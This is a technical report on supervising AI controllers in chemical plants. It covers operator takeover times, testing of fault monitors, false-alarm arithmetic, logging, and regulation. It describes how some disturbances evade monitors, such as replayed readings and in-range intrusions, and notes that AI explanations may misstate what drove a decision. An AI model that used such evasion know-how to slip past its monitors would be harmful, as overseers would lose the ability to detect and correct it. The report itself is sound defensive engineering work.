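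Even at 0.01 bar a minute, the operator has little time to spare. If an alarm flood lengthened the time for noticing from 2 minutes to the 7 that passed at Toledo, the column would trip a minute before the operator's action worked. Engineers should therefore plan for slow response times rather than average ones, such as the time within which 19 out of 20 crews finish a drill. They should also set a deadline for the operator to act. An action that needs 5 minutes to work must start by minute 18, when the pressure is 1.30 bar, so a program should begin reducing the feed before then if nobody has acted.

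Under the same allowances, an operator could not take over in time for two of the four OperAItor faults. The operator needs 17 minutes after detection, but the pump failure leaves only 4.9 minutes and the condenser failure 11.7.

Operators can respond faster by switching to the fallback first and diagnosing the fault afterwards. If the operator needs only a minute to decide to leave AI control, the total time falls from 19 minutes to 10, and the column can tolerate a pressure rise of 0.023 bar a minute. This works only if the fallback can deal with the fault and operators know they may use it without asking, as some at Yokkaichi apparently did not.

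An earlier warning would also help. Honeywell (2025) reported preliminary results from a pilot of forecasting software at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a unit that turns heavy oil residue into lighter products and solid coke. The software forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. On the column, a warning 12 minutes before the alarm would raise the spare time from 4 minutes to 16. But at 0.01 bar a minute, the pressure would still be at its normal 1.00 bar when that warning came, so the software would have to recognise the fault from other signs.

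Five events are too few to show how reliable the forecasts are, and the figures come from the company that sells the software. The 12-minute average could also include much shorter warnings, since 2, 2, 3, 3 and 50 minutes average 12. Honeywell does not report how many forecasts were false or how many events were missed, so nobody can calculate how often a warning is right. A "potential" event that operators prevented is also hard to distinguish from one that would never have happened. The pilot justifies a larger trial, but no plant should add 12 minutes to its takeover calculation because of it.

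### Supervising automation that rarely fails

The 2 minutes for noticing and 10 for diagnosis assume an operator who is alert and well practiced. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation undermines both. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest, usually the hardest, to operators. Operators must then watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and take over with skills that have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

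Experiments support the first part of this argument. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 study, volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether reliable automation makes this worse. In their first experiment, people flew a simple aircraft simulation and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People caught 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept changing. In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the missed faults efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. Complacency seems to depend on having other tasks to do as well as on trusting the automation.

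Suppliers promote autonomous control for staffing changes that can make it harder for operators to take over. Honeywell, for example, promotes Experion Cognition partly as a way to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced operators run plants. Operators with more responsibilities have more competing tasks, and those with less experience take longer to diagnose a problem when the software hands over. The software may still help in ordinary upsets, especially where experienced staff are retiring. But if a unit has 100 abnormal situations a year and the AI resolves 95 of them, each of five shift crews would handle an average of one a year, probably of a kind too difficult for the AI.

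Alhazmi cites Bainbridge to support the opposite remedy, letting the AI handle abnormal situations as well. This would relieve operators of cases in which they now make mistakes. It could also be faster: in one of Alhazmi's runs, the AI's action took effect 3 minutes after the alarm (with the decision time simulated), well before the 10-minute diagnosis assumed here would finish. But the cases left to operators would be rarer and harder. If nobody can realistically take over from the AI in those cases, the plant needs an automatic fallback or shutdown for them, and its safety case should not count the operator as a protection.

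The laboratory figures do not transfer directly to a control room because the participants were not plant operators, the sessions lasted a few hours at most, and the automation failed far more often than a good industrial system would. Rarer failures would probably make people less watchful, though operators who have worked on a unit for years may notice signs that a volunteer would miss.

Newer experiments come closer to a real control room. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) simulated a formaldehyde plant and divided participants into four groups of 23 with different levels of support. One group worked without rationalised alarms, and the best-supported group had an AI that helped with decisions. This design can separate the AI's contribution from that of better alarms and procedures, which supplier pilots seldom do. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with an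 average age of 25. The experiment therefore tests how AI support affects newcomers during an upset, but not how it affects operators who have worked for two years with an AI that has hardly ever failed.

### Keeping operators able to take over

CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can cause staff to lose their manual skills, and recommends training and clear procedures. The evidence for particular kinds of practice comes mostly from other fields, but it is specific enough for a plant to use.

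The most obvious way to keep operators' skills from fading is to schedule periods of manual running. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying skills had survived long use of automation fairly well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true of plant operators, a few hours a month of adjusting valves on a steady column would preserve manual control, the skill that fades least. Manual running still shows operators how the column currently responds, but it needs to be combined with practice in diagnosis.

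A simulator can provide that practice without endangering anyone. The Toledo refinery had a simulator for at least one other unit but none for the crude tower, and the CSB found that its operators learned to manage upsets on the job. Drills should begin without warning during routine work and include false readings, a stopped monitor and an AI that gives a confident but wrong diagnosis. Engineers can then replace the assumed 2 and 10 minutes in the takeover calculation with times measured in the drills. If crews consistently need 15 minutes to diagnose a fault, they can no longer take over in time on the column at 0.01 bar a minute, and the response has to become automatic.

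Some direct evidence supports having operators practice with an AI that fails. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced the aid's rare failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. The training reduced but did not eliminate complacency, so a plant should not rely on such training for any fault that leaves operators too little time to respond.

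Explanations of the AI's actions may mislead operators. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The participants judged reviews and answered law-school test questions rather than running a plant, but a fluent explanation of why the column needs less cooling could have the same effect. CISA calls it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants.

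An explanation is more useful if the operator can test it against plant readings. For example, "Closing the cooling valve because the vapour load is falling" should appear beside the steam flow and temperatures that would confirm it, and the pressure the AI expects in ten minutes. If the steam flow has not fallen, the operator has a reason to switch to the fallback, even without understanding the model.

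## Measuring what the monitors catch and what they miss

Operators can rely on an alarm, or on the absence of one, only if someone has measured how often the monitor is right. Measuring this requires faults with known causes and start times, and a well-run plant has very few of them.

### Testing with known faults

The most realistic test is to replay past incidents. Engineers feed old plant records, with their real noise and gaps, to the monitor in their original order and note when it first raises an alarm. But the records cover only incidents that somebody noticed, and they mix the effects of each fault with those of the operators' response. Companies seldom publish such records, but the *NoBOOM* collection includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

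Simulation can supply any number of faults, including ones too dangerous to cause on purpose, but simulated plants behave more regularly than real ones. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned detectors which did very well on the Tennessee Eastman simulation did very poorly in preliminary tests on a real laboratory distillation column. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 30 methods on data from pilot-scale distillation. Average scores were far below those usually reported for the simulation, and no method was consistently the best.

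A small real distillation column is a good compromise. Arweiler and colleagues built one with a two-litre reboiler. In many of their 119 experiments, they changed heater settings, disturbed the cooling, falsified sensor signals or added foaming agents, usually for 2 to 20 minutes. Most faulty runs have a matching fault-free run. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) uses the logged changes to recreate these experiments in a simulator, so researchers can compare the same fault in the real column and the simulation.

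Engineers can also add artificial faults to real recordings. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors this way, on data from the Tennessee Eastman simulation and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. The disturbances imitated an intruder who keeps every reading inside its permitted range. Each detector could flag at most 0.1% of normal samples, or about three a day. The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector of each kind flagged.

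| Disturbance | Classical: simulation / real loop | Neural: simulation / real loop |
|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% / 100% | 100% / 10% |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 100% / 100% | 90% / 1% |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 100% / 6% | 34% / 1% |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

On the real process, classical detectors such as PCA mostly kept the performance they had on the simulated one, while neural networks lost nearly all of theirs. The two processes also differ in other ways, so simulation may not explain the whole loss. The detectors' ranking partly carried over, so a plant can use a simulator to shortlist detectors, but it has to measure detection rates on its own data.

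A fault can also be unrealistically easy to find in an altered recording, because the recorded controllers cannot react to the false reading. On a live plant, their reaction would hide part of the error.

On the live plant, engineers can use only harmless test signals. They might lower the column's pressure setpoint by 0.01 bar, five times the normal noise, for half an hour. The cooling valve should move and the pressure reading should follow. A frozen or replayed reading will not follow, and the monitor should report the mismatch. This test checks the whole path from the process to the alarm, but it cannot show how the monitor would respond to a large fault.

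All of these tests make a monitor look better than it is if its designers know the faults in advance, because they can adjust it until it passes. A second team should choose some of the faults and keep them secret until every threshold is final. Once designers have seen how their monitor did on one of these faults, they can adjust it to that fault too, so the next secret test needs a new one. *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science* (2025) describes contests that use two hidden datasets, one to rank entries during the contest and another, used only at the end, to choose the winner.

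The number of faults in the test also matters. A monitor that catches only 86% of faults has a 5% chance of catching 20 out of 20. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of faults, a monitor would have to catch 59 out of 59. Even then, the result would apply only to faults like those in the test.

### What to count

Three measures describe a monitor's performance. The detection rate is the share of faults for which the monitor raises an alarm between the start of the fault and a stated deadline. The false-alarm rate is the number of alarms it raises when there is no fault, counted over a period such as a shift. The detection delay is the time from the start of the fault to the alarm.

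Researchers count detections and false alarms differently. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) treats an alarm that comes before the fault as false, even if a fault follows. *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (2026) counts a fault as detected if a lasting symptom appears anywhere in the recording, but acknowledges that the alarm may have come too early or pointed to the wrong cause. By this rule, a monitor whose alarm never stops would score 100%. Some models came close to this in *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for power-grid protection. When the type of grid changed, they missed almost no faults but also flagged nearly every normal sample.

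A rate per sample can also understate how well a monitor detects faults. An hour-long fault sampled every 30 seconds produces 120 samples. If a monitor flags 12 of them in a row, its rate per sample is only 10%, but it has found the fault. Blakely's percentages are rates per sample, so a low one does not always mean that the monitor would miss the disturbance.

Average detection delay can mislead when it leaves out undetected faults. *SensorSCAN* (2022), a study of fault diagnosis in chemical processes, calculates the average this way. On that measure, a monitor that finds three obvious faults out of ten in an average of one minute scores better than one that finds all ten in an average of five. The share of faults found before the deadline is a better measure.

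Monitors cannot avoid part of the delay, because a fault takes time to affect any sensor. Arweiler and colleagues call this time the blind phase. In one experiment, 26 seconds passed between a change in the pressure setpoint and its first visible effect, so an alarm during that time could only have been right by chance.

### Moving the threshold

A monitor's threshold controls all three measures at once. Take a monitor that checks a residual once a minute and raises an alarm above $h$ standard deviations of its normal noise. If a fault shifts the residual by $d$ standard deviations, the chances of an alarm on one reading are:

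$$P_{\text{false}} = 1-\Phi(h), \qquad P_{\text{detect}} = 1-\Phi(h-d)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$. For a fault with a $d$ of 3, and readings whose noise is independent, the results are:

| Threshold $h$ | False alarms | Average time to detection | Faults caught within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 a day | 1.2 minutes | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 2 a day | 2 minutes | 97% |
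| 4 | One every 22 days | 6.3 minutes | 58% |

The highest threshold is a poor choice if the operator must know about a fault within five minutes. If a delay of an hour is acceptable, the same threshold catches nearly every fault of this size and rarely raises a false alarm. Engineers should therefore work out the deadline from the process safety time first, then choose the highest threshold that still meets it.

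At a fixed threshold, a monitor that runs more tests is more likely to raise a false alarm. In *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026), a monitor checked 20 connections in a simulated network over 151 overlapping periods. Ordinary noise should have crossed the alarm threshold in only 1% of individual tests, but 90% of the fault-free runs still produced an alarm. The strictest rule reduced this to 10% but missed 18 of 40 real changes, while the loosest rule missed none.

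### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Let a real fault occur in 1 of every 1,000 shifts, and let the monitor detect 95% of faults and raise a false alarm in 1% of normal shifts. The probability that an alarm is real is:

$$\frac{0.001\times0.95}{0.001\times0.95+0.999\times0.01}\approx 0.087$$

Only about 9% of alarms are real. At three shifts a day, operators would see about ten false alarms and one real one in 11 months (1,000 shifts).

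Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that look for computer intruders. The same is true here. A perfect detection rate would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9% to 9.1%, but cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of shifts would raise it to 49%. With the earlier PCA monitor, which raises seven false alarms a day, only about one alarm in 2,500 would be real.

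An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. When this one sounds, the probability of a fault rises from 0.1% to 9%, which justifies a ten-minute check against an independent gauge but not an automatic shutdown. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* makes a similar point about fire alarms, which are mostly false but worth the disruption because they save lives. A plant can accept more false alarms when the response to them is less disruptive.

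### What a second check adds

A second monitor with the same performance can confirm the first one's alarms or catch faults the first one misses. How much it helps depends heavily on whether the two monitors' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Faults caught | False alarms per 1,000 shifts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95% | 10 | 9% |
| Two independent monitors, both must agree | 90% | 0.1 | 90% |
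| Two monitors with a shared sensor, both must agree | 90% | 5 | 15% |
| Two independent monitors, either is enough | 99.75% | 20 | 5% |

The third row assumes that the shared sensor causes half of each monitor's false alarms. When it causes one, both monitors give the same false alarm. Sharing a sensor also limits how many faults a backup monitor can catch. If the sensor sticks during 4% of faults and hides them, the monitors that rely on it can't catch more than 96% of faults, however many monitors there are.

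Besides sensors, two monitors may share a database, network, clock or power supply. They may also be based on the same simulator or on one engineer's mistaken idea of what is normal. Engineers can list what each pair of monitors has in common and then make each shared item fail in the simulator. If freezing the database stops eight of the twelve monitors on the column from raising alarms, those eight count as one monitor for this failure.

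Monitors also need to measure different things from one another. One of Blakely's detectors measures how fast readings change. It did no better than chance on a disturbance that shifted readings by a fixed amount, because a constant shift leaves the difference between successive readings unchanged. It also ranked sensors stuck at one value as less anomalous than healthy ones, because a stuck reading has no noise. PCA, which compares the values themselves, separated the stuck sensors from normal data perfectly.

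Comparing the faults found by two independent monitors gives an estimate of how many both missed. If one found 20 faults, the other found 18, and 15 were found by both, the estimated total is $20\times18/15=24$. Together they found 23, so they probably missed about one. The estimate will be too low if the monitors tend to miss the same faults.

### Failures matched with monitors

The table shows how the monitors from earlier sections perform against the main kinds of failure. A monitor catches a failure late if the plant drifts or runs without protection before the alarm.

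| Failure | Caught by | Caught late by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pressure reading | Comparison with an independent transmitter | PCA, if a small error grows slowly | Limits on the reading itself |
| Stuck valve | Comparison of commanded and measured position | Level or pressure alarms | A validator that checks only the command |
| Slow fouling | Comparison with a clean condenser's valve opening | A fixed limit on the valve opening | Pressure limits, until the valve is fully open |
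| Unfamiliar feed | Distance from the training data, if a sensor responds to the feed | Forecast errors, laboratory results | Instrument checks, software comparison |
| Wrong specification | Usually nothing automatic | Reviews of product quality and near misses | Every monitor that applies the wrong rule |
| Altered software | Comparison with the approved copy | Changes in the pattern of control actions | Process limits, while the plant is steady |
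| Failed SIS channel | Built-in diagnostics, for some failures | The next proof test | All monitoring of the process |
| Several faults at once | Checks that use separate instruments | PCA, which may point to only one of them | Balances in which the errors cancel |

A wrong specification is the hardest fault to detect, because additional monitors built from the same document repeat its mistake. People have to find it by comparing the rules with what the plant is meant to do. Comparing the installed software with the approved version reliably finds unapproved changes, but only when the check runs. If it runs once a day, an unapproved change goes undetected for 12 hours on average.

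### Faults that the sensors cannot show

Some faults escape every possible monitor because they leave no trace in the readings. *Dynamic fault detection and diagnosis for alkaline water electrolyzer* (2024) writes the readings during a fault as:

$$y = \psi + f\phi$$

Here $\psi$ is what the instruments would have read without the fault, $f$ is the fault's size and $\phi$ is its direction, meaning which readings it changes and in what proportion. Let $W$ contain the plant's balances, so that fault-free readings give $W\psi=0$. The residual is then:

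$$r = Wy = f\,W\phi$$

If $W\phi$ is zero, the residual is zero no matter how large the fault becomes. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017), the manual for a software package, includes tests for this condition, so engineers can check a proposed set of sensors before buying it.

The simplest example is two flow meters in series on the column's bottoms line. The true flow into the line is 27 kmol/h, and the residual is the first reading minus the second, so $W=(1,-1)$.

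| Fault | First meter | Second meter | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second meter reads 6 low | 27 | 21 | 6 |
| Leak of 6 between the meters | 27 | 21 | 6 |
| Both meters read 6 low | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Leak of 6, and second meter reads 6 high | 27 | 27 | 0 |

A monitor can detect the first two faults but cannot tell them apart, and it cannot detect the last two at all. With another measurement, the column's total balance (a feed of 100 and a distillate flow of 73) immediately reveals the two low meters. It does not reveal the leak in the last row, because both bottoms readings also agree with that balance. Finding the leak would take a leak detector or a walk along the pipe. *Simultaneous Detectability of Process and Sensor Faults* (2020) offers a way to identify such combinations in water networks in advance and to find the sensor responsible.

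Averaging can reveal a fault with a small effect, but no amount of averaging can reveal one with a $W\phi$ of zero. If each meter has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 1.4, so a leak of 2 between them is hard to see in one pair of readings. Averaging ten independent pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.45, which makes the leak obvious.

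A monitor can also miss a fault because of its method rather than its sensors. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) describes a test with ten simulated Tennessee Eastman plants, in which a small fault affected only one plant at a time. PCA found none of the faults, while methods that allow for nonlinear relationships between variables found them. Before buying another sensor, engineers should therefore check whether a different calculation on the existing readings would be enough.

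Replayed readings probably escaped all of Blakely's detectors because, as the algebra shows, readings that were once true still satisfy the plant's usual relations. The setpoint test can expose them if its timing is unpredictable.

### Detecting a fault and recovering from it

A high detection rate does not mean that the plant can be saved. Arweiler and colleagues report a fault in the cooling-water supply that showed clearly in the temperature readings, but the reboiler still ran dry and the column had to shut down. The monitor in OperAItor also confirmed condenser failures that no single permitted action could correct.

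Test results should therefore show what happened after each fault, up to recovery or failure. In a hypothetical test with 100 injected faults, a monitor might detect 95, 80 of them early enough to respond. If the diagnosis is right for 70 of those 80, and a workable response exists for 60 of those 70, the detection rate is 95% but the plant recovers from only 60% of the faults. Detecting the missed faults would help with only 5 of the 40 failures. The other 35 need faster detection, better diagnosis, or equipment such as a second condenser.

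When recovery is impossible, engineers should count an orderly shutdown completed before the trip as a success.

### What a clean record proves

Operating experience seems to avoid the problems of artificial tests. The learned controller at ENEOS, for example, has been in use for more than four years, or about 35,000 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of none in a time $T$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

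$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Four years without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.75 a year. A controller that averaged 0.75 failures a year would still have a 5% chance of running for four years without one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, explains that this is what the 95% means. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit.

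To show a failure rate below 1 per 100,000 hours, the controller would have to run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. A single failure would extend this to 54 years. Ten plants could collect the 300,000 hours in 3.4 years, but only if they ran the same software under comparable conditions.

The constant-rate assumption is doubtful for any real plant, because equipment wears, feeds change, and retraining produces a new controller. If engineers replaced the controller after two of the four years, the current version has run for only two years, and the upper limit on its failure rate is 1.5 failures a year.

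Hours are also a poor unit of evidence because most are uneventful. If the 35,000 hours included only 20 serious upsets and the controller handled them all, its chance of failing in the next one could still be as high as 14%. Those 20 upsets may also resemble one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates the minimum confidence justified by a series of tests whose results may depend on one another.

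The record must also be complete, but staff may not know whether the controller or a faulty pump caused a stoppage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends the least favourable reading of such evidence. Counting one doubtful stoppage in four years as a controller failure raises the limit from 0.75 to about 1.2 a year.

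### Evidence beyond operating hours

Simulation can produce upsets much faster than a plant. If the controller handles all of 3,000 randomly chosen upsets, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.1% of such upsets, but only for the simulated plant and the kinds of upset in the simulator. The upsets must be random because, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out, a search that finds one failure shows that failure is possible but not how often it happens.

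Path sampling is a more efficient way to study very rare events, because it starts new simulations from states already partway to the accident. Suppose the column's pressure reaches 1.12 bar in one simulated shift in 100, then 1.25 bar in one in 50 runs started from there, and then the trip at 1.35 bar in one in 20 runs started from 1.25 bar. The probability of a trip is then one in 100,000 shifts. Running 1,000 simulations at each stage, 3,000 in all, gives a usable estimate, while 3,000 ordinary runs would probably not include a single trip. Oktem, Arbogast and colleagues used such a method to study rare abnormal events in a simulated polystyrene reactor. They then trained a model to predict from the process variables how likely an abnormal event was.

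Near misses, such as the column's excursions above 1.25 bar, provide similar evidence from the real plant, but only about failures that develop gradually. If somebody disables a trip by mistake, there may be no smaller version of the event to count.

Engineers' analysis of a controller's design gives a starting estimate of its reliability, which the operating record then updates. A few years without a failure can be strong evidence against a poor design. For example, a controller might have either a good design, with 0.1 failures a year, or a poor one, with 1 a year. If both are equally likely at first, four clean years raise the probability of the good design to 97%. If the engineers' analysis had given the good design only a 10% chance, the same record would raise it to 80%. The record is much less useful for distinguishing a good design from an excellent one. If the choice is between 0.1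 and 0.01 failures a year, and both are equally likely at first, four clean years raise the probability of the better design only from 50% to 59%.

A plant has to rely on independent protection for this last distinction. If the controller caused 0.75 demands a year, the limit from the four-year record, and the column's trip failed on 0.88% of them, there would be one accident in about 150 years. This calculation assumes that the controller and the trip fail independently. The record cannot show that they do, because a common cause of failure that has not yet occurred would not appear in it.

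## Running the checks on a schedule, keeping records and meeting the law

Operating hours count as evidence only if the plant kept testing its protections during those hours and recorded the results. At Texas City, a supervisor initialled alarm tests that nobody had done. At Buncefield, 14 failures of one gauge were missing from the defect log. Both sites kept operating despite these lapses. On an autonomous plant, software can make such lapses harder to ignore by letting the AI's permission to act expire when a check is overdue and returning the column to its fallback controller.

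### A schedule for the example column

On average, a fault stays hidden for half the interval between checks, so the interval should depend on how much harm the fault could do in that time. The schedule below is an example, and a real plant would set its own limits.

| When | Checks | Responsible | Result that ends autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Validity of readings, operating limits, distance from training data, counters of the monitors and validator | Software, with the board operator | Two unrelated alarms at once, or a stopped validator |
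| Each shift | Control-room pressure against an independent gauge; list of bypasses; running software against the approved copy | Incoming and outgoing operators | A pressure difference above 0.03 bar, or an unapproved change to the AI or its limits |
| Weekly | A known fault fed to each monitor; a small setpoint test; rejected proposals and operator overrides | Control engineer | A missed test fault that nobody can explain and correct that day |
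| Monthly | Excursions above 1.25 bar, false alarms, laboratory purity, condenser effectiveness, practice switch to the fallback | Process engineer and shift crews | Two excursions above 1.25 bar, or a failed switch |
| Yearly | Proof test of the trip, review of the hazard study and rules, unannounced takeover drills | Safety engineer from outside the AI team | A failed or overdue proof test |
| After every change | Replay of past upsets, new monitor limits, updated approved copy, test of the fallback | The person requesting the change, with a separate approver | Any test left unfinished |

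The monthly limit on excursions is based on the earlier assumption that the pressure passes 1.25 bar about once a year at the normal setpoint. At that rate, two or more excursions would occur by chance in about one of every 300 months.

Some check results, such as a bypassed trip, call for tighter limits on the AI instead of a full stop. A permission that expires during an upset should not force a switch before the upset is over. The system can warn the engineer a day before the permission expires and, if nobody does the test, switch at the next steady period before a final deadline.

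Each scheduled check should produce evidence that it took place. For the weekly test, that evidence is the injected fault, the monitor's response and the time between them, all of which software can record. An initialled form is not enough, because someone can initial it without running the test. The person who decides whether the AI may resume should not have a bonus that depends on the steam the AI saves.

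### What to log

After an incident, investigators have to find out whether the AI had false data, made a bad decision, passed a poor check or gave a sound command that the equipment didn't carry out. They need a record of every stage. An invented one for the column might contain:

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with the time of each reading | Pressure 1.10 bar at 14:02:00 | Whether the data were true and recent |
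| Software versions | AI version 8, validator version 3 | Which programs to test afterwards |
| AI's proposal | Raise the feed by 10 kmol/h | Whether the decision was sound |
| Validator's verdict | Cut the increase to 4 kmol/h | Whether the check worked |
| Command delivered | Feed setpoint 104 kmol/h at 14:02:10 | Whether the approved command arrived |
| Measured result | Feed flow 100 kmol/h at 14:05:00 | Whether the equipment responded |
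| Operator's action | Switch to the fallback at 14:06:00 | When a person stepped in, and from what state |

Here the approved command arrived but the flow did not change, so the investigation should start with the feed valve and its flow meter. Without the last three entries, investigators would suspect the AI first.

These entries come from several computers, whose clocks must agree. Suppose the AI's log shows a command to close the cooling valve at 14:02:10, and the control system shows the pressure starting to rise at 14:02:30, so the AI seems to have caused the rise. If the AI's clock was 45 seconds slow, however, it gave the command at 14:02:55, when the pressure was already rising. The command was still wrong, but something else started the rise. If each clock can be off by one second in either direction, events less than two seconds apart can appear in the wrong order. The plant should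 set all its clocks from one source and regularly log how far each one drifts.

Storage limits don't justify keeping less data. Recording 200 values every second, at 8 bytes each, takes about 138 megabytes a day and 50 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory card. The log should keep the raw values, and the AI should not be able to edit or delete them.

Operators need a fuller record for a language model than for a learned controller, because running the model again may not reproduce its decision. The log must include the model's complete instructions, the plant data the model received and its complete reply. It should also include the model's explanation, but only as another output, because the explanation may not describe what produced the decision.

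### A retrained model, from request to restored authority

Suppose the acetone in the column's feed falls from 70.7% to 66%, a level not covered in the AI's training. The distance monitor's reading repeatedly exceeds its limit, and the column switches to its fallback controller. Technicians check the analysers and flow meters and find no faults, so the process engineer asks for a retrained model, version 9. The column can run safely on the fallback while the model is retrained, although it uses more steam.

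The request has to go through management of change, the procedure by which a plant reviews a modification before making it. The US process safety rule requires this procedure to cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump that meets the same specification. A retrained model shouldn't qualify, even if its file has the same name and format, because retraining is meant to change its behaviour.

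Engineers then replay 40 past upsets through versions 8 and 9. The commands differ noticeably in nine of them, and the new feed explains eight of these differences. The ninth upset is a loss of cooling water, in which version 9 waits two minutes longer before it reduces the steam. Its new training data included plenty of operation with isopropanol but no cooling failures. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), warns that continued learning can overemphasise common data and neglect rare but critical conditions. The engineers add the old upsets to the training data and produce version 10, which must go through the whole replay again.

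Version 10 passes, but the safety engineer notices that it would hold the pressure at 1.05 bar, whereas version 8 held it at 1.00 bar. Under the earlier assumptions, this would triple the demands on the trip, which a review of control performance alone would have missed. The approval therefore caps the setpoint at 1.00 bar until somebody recalculates the requirements for the safety instrumented system (SIS).

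The team recalculates the monitors' limits, adds version 10's hash to the approved copy and shows the operators what will change. The model then spends 28 days in advisory mode. Before the model takes control, the crew switches to the fallback and back again to confirm that the valves don't jump. A 35-day closed-loop trial follows, with smaller permitted moves than usual. The plant manager, who did not request the change, then restores the normal ranges, except for the cap on pressure.

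If training and review take ten days, the whole process lasts 73 days, so the plant can approve at most five versions a year, one after another. A supplier that offers monthly updates will find this slow, but the plant can skip most of them. It should be able to refuse an update without losing support for the version it already runs.

### The security agencies' advice on monitoring

Much of this routine matches the joint guidance that CISA and partner agencies from the US, Australia and five other countries published in December 2025. The shared elements are an inventory of AI components, logs under the AI's own identity, a known good state to restore, and thresholds for returning to non-AI control. Operators should also list the components that rely on the AI in the inventory.

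The advice extends to contracts. Suppliers should disclose where their models run and tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should keep the power to disable AI features. The agencies also want plants to cover AI failures in their existing safety procedures and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI, and to hold regular reviews with suppliers and operators.

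This is sound advice, but an engineer can't build a monitor from it alone. The agencies don't specify how often to run a check or how far an output may fall before the plant switches back. In their example of an AI that predicts generator failures, they set numerical goals for downtime and cost but require only that false alarms be "rare". The guidance is also voluntary, including its warning against using language models for safety decisions.

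### The binding rules for process plants

The main US rule is the process safety management standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces. It dates from 1992 and doesn't mention AI. It applies when a process holds at least a threshold quantity, which for flammable liquids is generally 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). The column's reboiler normally holds only about 1.8 tonnes, but the standard treats connected vessels as one process, so the contents of the reactor and drums count too.

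A plant above the threshold must inspect and test its controls, alarms and interlocks and document the results. It must update its hazard analysis at least every five years and audit its compliance every three. After an incident that caused or could have caused a catastrophic release, it must begin an investigation within 48 hours and keep the report for five years. These duties also apply to an AI that controls the column, because it is part of the process, even though they don't mention AI.

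The EU's counterpart is the Seveso Directive of 2012, which member states apply through their own laws. Operators with large enough quantities of dangerous substances must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove to the authorities that they have done so. Their safety management must cover monitoring, control and planned changes. Sites with the largest quantities must also review a full safety report at least every five years. If a modification could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the operator must inform the authorities first. This requirement could apply to putting an AI in charge of a hazardous unit, but probably not to retraining it on a slightly different feed.

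The EU's Machinery Regulation has more specific rules on software, but it covers machines, such as compressors, not chemical processes as such. It applies from January 20, 2027. For machines whose behaviour can evolve, it requires records of the safety software's decisions to be kept for one year and a log of the installed versions to be kept for five years.

In July 2026, the EU adopted an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, under which most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including those on logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These must apply by August 2, 2028.

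### When the AI Act treats plant AI as high-risk

The AI Act's strictest duties for industrial systems apply only to AI that it classifies as high-risk. One way AI can fall into that class is as a safety component in critical infrastructure. This category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production.

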